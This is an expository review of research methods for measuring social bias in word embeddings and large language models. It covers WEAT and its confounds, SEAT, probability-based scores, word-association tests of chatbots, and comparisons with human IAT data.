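The draft of the 2017 paper made a stronger claim than the published version. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) wrote that the meaning of words "necessarily reflects regularities latent in our culture". The published title drops "necessarily", and the text only raises the possibility that the statistics of language reflect all implicit human biases. The weaker wording is easier to defend because ten tests on English text can't establish what every corpus must contain.

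In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) tested how changing the corpus affects the score, using 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. A GloVe embedding of these articles associated science with men and the arts with women, with an effect size of 1.14.

Retraining the embedding once for every article would have taken far too long, so the researchers estimated how much subtracting one article's co-occurrences from the table would move the vectors of the WEAT words. They ranked the articles by the estimated change in the WEAT score, removed the most influential ones in batches, and retrained. The estimates correlated almost perfectly with the actual changes.

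Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the association, 0.07% of the total, reversed its direction. Removing the top 10,000 also cut the effect size in a word2vec embedding from 1.35 to 0.11, although the researchers had chosen those articles using GloVe. When they removed 10,000 articles at random, the score did not change significantly in any of six attempts. Neither kind of removal noticeably reduced accuracy on analogy puzzles.

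This is much better evidence about causes than any of the correlations, because only the text changed. The articles' effects are also mostly what one would expect. Those that strengthened the association included obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. *For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky* was among those that weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words on the WEAT lists, only synonyms, as one would expect if second-order co-occurrence matters.

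Astronomy features so heavily because *astronomy* was the rarest of the science words, and Brunet and colleagues found that the vectors of rare words moved most when they removed articles. A handful of articles can therefore shift the vectors of one or two rare words enough to change the average for the whole set. The reversal shows that the score depends on the text, but it doesn't mean that 0.07% of the articles held nearly all of the newspaper's gender stereotypes.

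### Does training amplify the text?

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, asked whether an embedding exaggerates the associations in its corpus. They measured a word's gender association by the dot product of its vector with the difference between two gendered words, scaled to length 1. They call this the relational inner product association. If the vectors reproduced the co-occurrence table perfectly, it would be proportional to

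$$\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}$$

where *p*(*w* | *x*) is how often *w* occurs near the gendered word *x*. In the invented corpus where *nurse* had a PMI of 2 with *she* and −1 with *he*, this logarithm is 3, the gap between the two. One can therefore calculate what the association should be from the text alone and compare it with the association in the trained vectors. For word2vec on Wikipedia, the average sizes were:

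| Words | In the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as *queen* | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Gendered by stereotype, such as *nurse* | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Neutral | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The female association of *nurse* rose from 0.190 in the text to 1.047 in the embedding, while neutral words barely changed on average. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to second-order co-occurrence, which can bring *nurse* closer to *woman* than their direct co-occurrences would. Whether this counts as amplification depends partly on how the term is defined. The figure for the text counts only direct co-occurrence, which can be misleading because of phrases like *male nurse*. Some of the increase may reflect an association that was already in the text, through other words that appear near both *nurse* and *woman*.

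### Choice of words and the size of the score

Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed that a tester can get a desired result by choosing the attribute words. *Door* comes out as more male than *curtain* when the attribute words are *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when they are *man* and *woman*. Both comparisons have an effect size of 2 and a reported p-value of 0.

These numbers come from using one word per set. With only two target words, the effect size is always 2 or −2, and there are only two possible splits. If the real split is counted, as in the example with four names, the p-value can't be below 0.5. The 2017 tests used between 6 and 32 target words per set, taken from earlier studies, so this trick does not explain their results. The trick is still a good reason to distrust a WEAT score based on a few words that the tester chose.

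Ethayarajh and colleagues also object that cosine similarity divides by vector length. Frequent words have longer vectors, so a word with the same PMI with *he* and *she* can have a nonzero association if *he* is more common. They conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their proof shows that neutral words can appear biased, which is a serious fault, but the same error could also cancel part of a real association.

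*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that the effect size can also be zero when there is bias. If each target set has one word with an association of 0.10 and one with −0.08, the averages are equal and *d* is 0, even though each of the four words leans toward one of the attribute sets. An association of zero for a single word means that it leans toward neither set by cosine similarity, but the sizes of these associations aren't comparable between tests.

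### Word frequency

In the English Wikipedia, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought that unequal frequencies would rarely matter for gender, because pairs like *man* and *woman* are about equally common. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words in Wikipedia and trained embeddings on the result. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its associations, so no word should lean male or female. Frequent words still leaned male with both word2vec and GloVe, and rare words leaned female with GloVe.

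The reason is that the vectors partly encode how common a word is, and frequent words end up close to other frequent words. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing *he* until only about 10,000 uses remained. In the resulting GloVe embedding, *war* and *battle* looked more female than *hostess*. The imbalance between the pronouns was far larger than in ordinary text, but the shuffled corpus had Wikipedia's real frequencies. A score based directly on PMI showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it misses second-order associations.

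Word frequency is a particular problem for tests that use racial names. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, calculated WEAT scores from tweets in 214 US metropolitan areas. Areas with higher scores also had more anti-Black bias on the IAT, with a correlation of 0.23. Once they controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets relative to white names, the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, and rare names tend to end up closer to unpleasant words, whatever people write about their bearers, because positive words are more common than negative ones.

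Van Loon and colleagues compared regions and used word2vec, so their finding does not prove that the 2017 result for racial names came from frequency. It does make that result hard to interpret, because many African American names were too rare to include. The best way to guard against this problem is to compare groups of words that are equally common. *A historical evaluation of the disease avoidance theory of xenophobia* (Sunsay, 2023) found that names of native peoples were closer to words of disgust than names of other groups were, and the two groups of names had similar frequencies.

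The correlations with population records are less vulnerable to this problem, because word frequency could produce the 0.90 correlation for occupations only if the common occupation words named the occupations with the fewest women. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022), a review for social psychologists, concluded that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias. It drew partly on studies that compare embeddings with real-world discrimination, which support that conclusion better than a high effect size alone.

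### What the comparison hides

A WEAT score compares two groups, so it doesn't measure either group's associations separately. In *ML-EAT*, Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) reran the ten GloVe tests and calculated a separate effect size for each group. A positive number means the group is closer to the first attribute, and an asterisk marks a significant result.

| Test | WEAT | First group | Second group |
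|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects: pleasant or unpleasant | 1.50* | 0.60* | −0.69* |
| Young and old people's names: pleasant or unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* |
| Male and female names: career or family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| European American and African American names: pleasant or unpleasant | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 |

Old people's names are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, but less so than young people's names. Female names are associated with family, but male names have no significant association with either career or family. Flowers and insects have significant associations in opposite directions, but no pair of social groups in the tests does.

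The relative score is useful if names of every kind tend to appear near pleasant words, because subtracting one group's association from the other's removes that shared tendency. But the subtraction can turn a tiny difference into a large effect size. European American names had an average cosine of 0.12 with pleasant words and 0.09 with unpleasant ones. For African American names, the averages were −0.01 and 0.00, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to a lack of text containing those names. The effect size of 1.40 comes from a gap of about 0.04 between the two groups in how much closer their names are to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones.

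Historical comparisons can mislead in the same way. In embeddings of books from different decades, the association of mathematics with men and the arts with women had an effect size of 0.07 around 1960 and 1.25 in the 1990s. Neither mathematics nor the arts had a significant association with either gender in either decade, so the larger effect size does not show that an old stereotype had returned.

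## Evidence from contextual models and chatbots

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs one vector for each word, but a contextual model such as BERT gives *Katie* a different vector in every sentence. To compare *Katie* with *love*, researchers must choose sentences to put both words in, and the result depends partly on those sentences. Outsiders usually can't see the vectors of commercial chatbots at all.

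### The Sentence Encoder Association Test

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which adapts WEAT to programs that turn a whole sentence into one vector. SEAT puts the WEAT words into sentences that add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Katie." and "There is love." It then runs the same calculation as WEAT on the resulting vectors.

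They tested seven encoders. The simplest averages the GloVe vectors of the words in the sentence. InferSent, GenSen and the Universal Sentence Encoder produce sentence vectors directly. ELMo, GPT (the original 2018 model) and BERT produce a vector for every word or word fragment, so the researchers had to combine these vectors or pick one. The table gives some of the effect sizes, and an asterisk marks results that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

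| Test | Averaged GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness: single words | 1.50* | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness: sentences | 1.56* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| European American and African American names, pleasantness: sentences | 0.52* | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male and female names, career or family: sentences | 1.74* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
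| "Angry black woman" stereotype: sentences | 0.62* | 0.52 | −0.07 | −0.17 |

BERT scores 0.08 on the career test, compared with 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors, but the test could easily be missing an association between men and careers. With single words, it also fails to find that BERT associates flowers with pleasantness more than it does insects, and nobody thinks that BERT's developers removed that association.

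Closely related tests also give conflicting results. One compares mathematics with the arts and another compares science with the arts, so they should give similar results. For averaged GloVe vectors, the sentence versions of both tests have a p-value of 10⁻⁵. For BERT, the p-values are 10⁻⁵ for mathematics and 0.14 for science, and for GPT they are 0.89 and 10⁻⁴. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may carry more meaning for these encoders than intended, or that cosine similarity may measure similarity poorly for their vectors.

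"On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders" concludes that the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence". Even a positive result may not hold beyond the words and sentences tested. Results also reach statistical significance more easily with sentences than with single words, probably because each name appears in several templates, which adds items to the test without adding names.

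Using sentences made some new tests possible, including the "angry black woman" test, which compares how close Black and white women's names are to adjectives from the stereotype and to the opposites of those adjectives. The encoders with the clearest results were averaged GloVe, InferSent and GenSen.

May and colleagues also ran two tests for a double bind. In a 2004 experiment by Madeline Heilman and colleagues, people saw women who had clearly succeeded in a typically male job as less likeable than equally successful men. When the success was ambiguous, people saw the women as less competent than the men. The first test therefore compared likeability words with sentences that described a man or woman as "an engineer with superior technical skills", and the second compared competence words with sentences that said only that the person was an engineer. After the correction, the only significant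 results came from control sentences that didn't mention engineering. These results showed a stereotype linking women with incompetence in general, but not a double bind.

### Word probabilities and natural sentences

One repair replaces cosine similarity with the model's own predictions. BERT's training consists of predicting words that have been blanked out of sentences, so a tester can blank out the first word of "he is a programmer" and read off the probability of *he*. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, divide this by the probability of *he* when *programmer* is blank too, and take the logarithm:

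$$\log\frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{prior}}}$$

The bias score is this number for *he* minus the same number for *she*. Suppose *he* has a probability of 0.6 with *programmer* visible and 0.4 without it, while *she* has 0.1 and 0.2. The logarithms of the ratios are 0.41 and −0.69, so the score is 1.10 towards *he*. As with pointwise mutual information, the division corrects for how common each word is.

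Kurita and colleagues tried both methods on five of the WEAT topics. With cosine similarity, BERT's effect sizes ranged from 0.50 to 1.00, and none were significant. With probabilities, the effect sizes ranged from 0.85 to 1.13, and all were significant. But the researchers had also replaced the names with common words such as *he*, *women* and *black*, partly because names often made the templates ungrammatical. Some of the improvement may come from this change of words.

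The correction for common words also seems incomplete. In BERT, 88.5% of sampled titles for highly paid jobs leaned towards *he*, as did 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones. If most words lean towards *he*, the same lean in these job titles is weak evidence of a stereotype about well-paid work.

The other fix keeps cosine similarity but drops the artificial templates. In their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan (2021) took each word's vectors from sentences that people had written. They calculated the effect size for many random selections of sentences and combined the results. This gives an average effect size and shows how much the association varies with context, which a single template cannot show.

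### Association scores and behaviour

Researchers also built tests that measure what a system does instead of examining its vectors. WinoBias checks whether a system can link a pronoun to an occupation when the link goes against a stereotype. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs check whether it gives stereotyped sentences a higher probability than matched alternatives. BBQ checks whether it answers questions with a stereotype when the text doesn't contain the answer.

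If association scores predicted the results of such tests, they would be an easy way to find biased systems. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) checked whether WEAT scores predict these results, using hundreds of trained models. They trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, a similar method that also uses fragments of words. They then made each embedding more or less biased and measured how its WEAT score and the behaviour of a system built on it changed.

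The researchers changed the bias in two ways. They removed some sentences from the training text, either ones that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or ones that contradict it. They also moved finished vectors, such as those for *she* and *housekeeper*, further apart or closer together. The systems either worked out whom a pronoun refers to in English or detected hate speech in English and Spanish. The researchers measured bias in behaviour as a gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) or recall (the share of real cases it finds).

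No correlation held across all the conditions. For pronouns, WEAT scores correlated moderately and positively with both the precision and recall gaps when the system used word2vec, but not significantly when it used fastText. For English hate speech, the correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers moved the vectors and negative when they changed the text. For Spanish, there was no positive correlation overall, and the correlation with the precision gap was negative for gender bias with fastText.

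The pronoun test was also most similar to WEAT, since both use words for careers. This suggests that an association score can be informative about a task that uses the same associations, but not about bias in general. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good way to describe texts, and Garg and colleagues used embeddings of American books and newspapers for that purpose.

Their experiments used only static embeddings. They argue that a larger, more complicated model is unlikely to restore a relationship that is missing in a simple one, but they did not test this. Kurita and colleagues tested a BERT-based system that matches pronouns to names. It was more likely to leave female pronouns unmatched than male ones, especially when the topic leaned male. They call the relationship strong, but the correlation was only 0.207.

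### The LLM Word Association Test

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, devised a test that needs only a chatbot's answers. In their LLM Word Association Test, the prompt contains a shuffled list of words and two names or group labels, such as *Julia* and *Ben*. The chatbot has to write one of the two after each word. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the names, $X_a$ and $X_b$ are the words stereotypically linked to each, and *N* counts pairings, the score is

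$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1$$

Suppose the list has seven wedding words and seven office words. *Julia* gets five wedding words and one office word, and *Ben* gets two wedding words and six office words. The score is 5/6 + 6/8 − 1, or about 0.58. A completely stereotyped answer scores 1 and a completely reversed one scores −1.

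Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in eight models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. On BBQ, an ordinary bias test, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions by choosing "not enough info". But on the word association test, it scored 0.76 for gender and careers and 0.68 for gender and science. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.95 for careers, while the smallest Llama 2 model scored 0.01.

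Bai and colleagues' article counts 19 of the 21 stereotypes as present, but the table for the main round in its supplement marks only 15 as consistent. The results for race also depend heavily on the labels. The average score was 0.71 when the models assigned pleasant and unpleasant words to *black* or *white*, but −0.03 when the choice was between family names typical of Black and white Americans. *Black* has negative figurative meanings and *white* has positive ones, which could account for some of the first result. But a family name such as *Johnson* is a weak sign of race, so the second result is not good evidence that the models are neutral.

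Because GPT-4's own vectors were not available, the researchers compared its word association scores with WEAT scores from two OpenAI embedding models. The correlation was 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 when they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. For Llama 3 8B, whose vectors they could see, the averaged correlation reached 0.73 in one of the middle layers but was 0.30, and not significant, in the last layer.

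They also tested whether word association scores predicted decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Each increase of 1 in the word association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If the chance of a stereotyped decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

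This correlation is weaker evidence of prediction than it appears. GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairs were already in its context when it made the decisions, which also used the same groups and attribute words. The supplement calls the correlation mainly a "sanity check" and leaves open how well the test predicts other decisions.

GPT-4's answers were less biased when it judged one person at a time with a yes or no than when it had to divide two roles between two people. Karvonen and Marks had models decide which candidates to interview and found differences in favour of women and Black candidates. A model with a stereotyped word association score therefore won't necessarily reject women's job applications.

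### Reasoning and refusals

Many newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave the word association test to models with and without this step, using the 15 stereotypes that had been consistent in the earlier study.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
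|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models and may differ in ways other than reasoning. For Llama, the researchers only added an instruction to reason step by step.

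Apsel and Jones then tested words unrelated to social groups. *Cause* and *restore* are neutral in themselves, but people tend to write about causing damage and restoring peace. Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like *restore* with pleasant words and words like *cause* with unpleasant ones, and reasoning did not significantly change this in any of them. So reasoning doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. It may instead let a model recognise stereotypes and apply what it learned in training about avoiding them. Apsel and Jones point out that such a model could still be biased in ways this test doesn't detect.

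A model can also refuse to answer, which distorts a score if researchers count refusals as wrong answers. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) first estimated how often a model gave a valid answer and then analysed only the valid ones. Their test is closer to the original Implicit Association Test (IAT). The model sees a word such as *office* and must choose between "Male + Career" and "Female + Family" in one half of the test, or between "Male + Family" and "Female + Career" in the other. The correct choice is always the pair that contains the word's category, so a stereotype shows up as extra mistakes in the half that pairs male with family and female with career.

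The models gave valid answers more than 98% of the time, so refusals explain little of these results. For careers and family, Claude Sonnet 4's estimated accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower with the unstereotyped pairs, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 17.3. The drop was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, and GPT-5's drop was indistinguishable from zero. For science and the arts, the drops were 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1 points, in the same order.

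Each half of each test had only 80 words, so Claude's 8.6 points amount to about seven words. GPT-5's result doesn't show that it lacks the association, because a model that follows the sorting rule perfectly would score zero whatever it associates with men and women. The IAT avoids this problem in people by measuring reaction times. Cohen and Kincaid treat a zero as no detectable interference rather than proof of neutrality, and they describe their results as a snapshot of particular model versions.

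### Comparison with human response times

Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, tested whether distances between words in language models predict how quickly people respond in the gender and career IAT. Using data from 802,070 people in Britain and the United States, they compared 675 variants of 25 language models, ranging from simple word counts and word2vec to 12 large models from the Llama and Mistral families. For the large models, they used the fixed vectors of words and word fragments, not the models' answers.

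The average correlation with response times was 0.459 for the large models, 0.208 for word2vec and 0.177 for the simplest count-based models. Llama 2 7B had the highest correlation, at 0.659. A word2vec model with only 100 dimensions, trained on British television subtitles, reached 0.597. It also gave the largest improvement over a baseline that predicted response times from features such as word length and frequency.

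These correlations are absolute values, which ignore direction, and the large models' correlations often ran in the opposite direction to the simpler models'. A high number therefore doesn't mean that a model has the same stereotype as people. Porshnev and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the distances partly reflect spelling, because the large models split many names into pieces (Mistral splits *Michelle* into three). The results were almost the same in two random halves of the participants, but both halves had responded to the same words, so this doesn't show that the correlations would hold for other words.

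### Whether word pairing is implicit

Bai and colleagues call the biases they found implicit because the test measures them without asking the model for its opinion. They don't claim that a chatbot has an unconscious mind. The argument for the term is that GPT-4 rejects openly sexist statements but still pairs words in a stereotyped way, much as people with egalitarian views can show a bias on the IAT. Apsel and Jones add that human implicit bias may come from learning which things tend to occur together, as a language model's associations do.

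The objection is that "implicit" in psychology usually means automatic, and pairing words on request need not be automatic. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, tested this by giving people the same kind of task. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and borrows words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic or Berber. Participants and models assigned Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to names such as *Samira* or *Laura*.

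Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, both with reasoning set to the minimum. The other five models ranged from 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.05 for Qwen3 30B. The 40 human participants averaged 0.84. In 100 of their 160 attempts, they gave every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard word to the other, probably because they had noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. High scores partly reflect knowledge of where Straattaal comes from, so they are not all evidence of prejudice.

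Oldenhof and colleagues also asked people and models directly how strongly they associated each variety with a migration background. Across the models, these ratings correlated at 0.58 with the word-pairing scores. Among people, the ratings correlated at only 0.19 with a real IAT, which was not significant. The models thus seem to draw on much the same associations whether they are asked directly or indirectly, and Oldenhof and colleagues argue that the pairing task is better described as indirect than as implicit.
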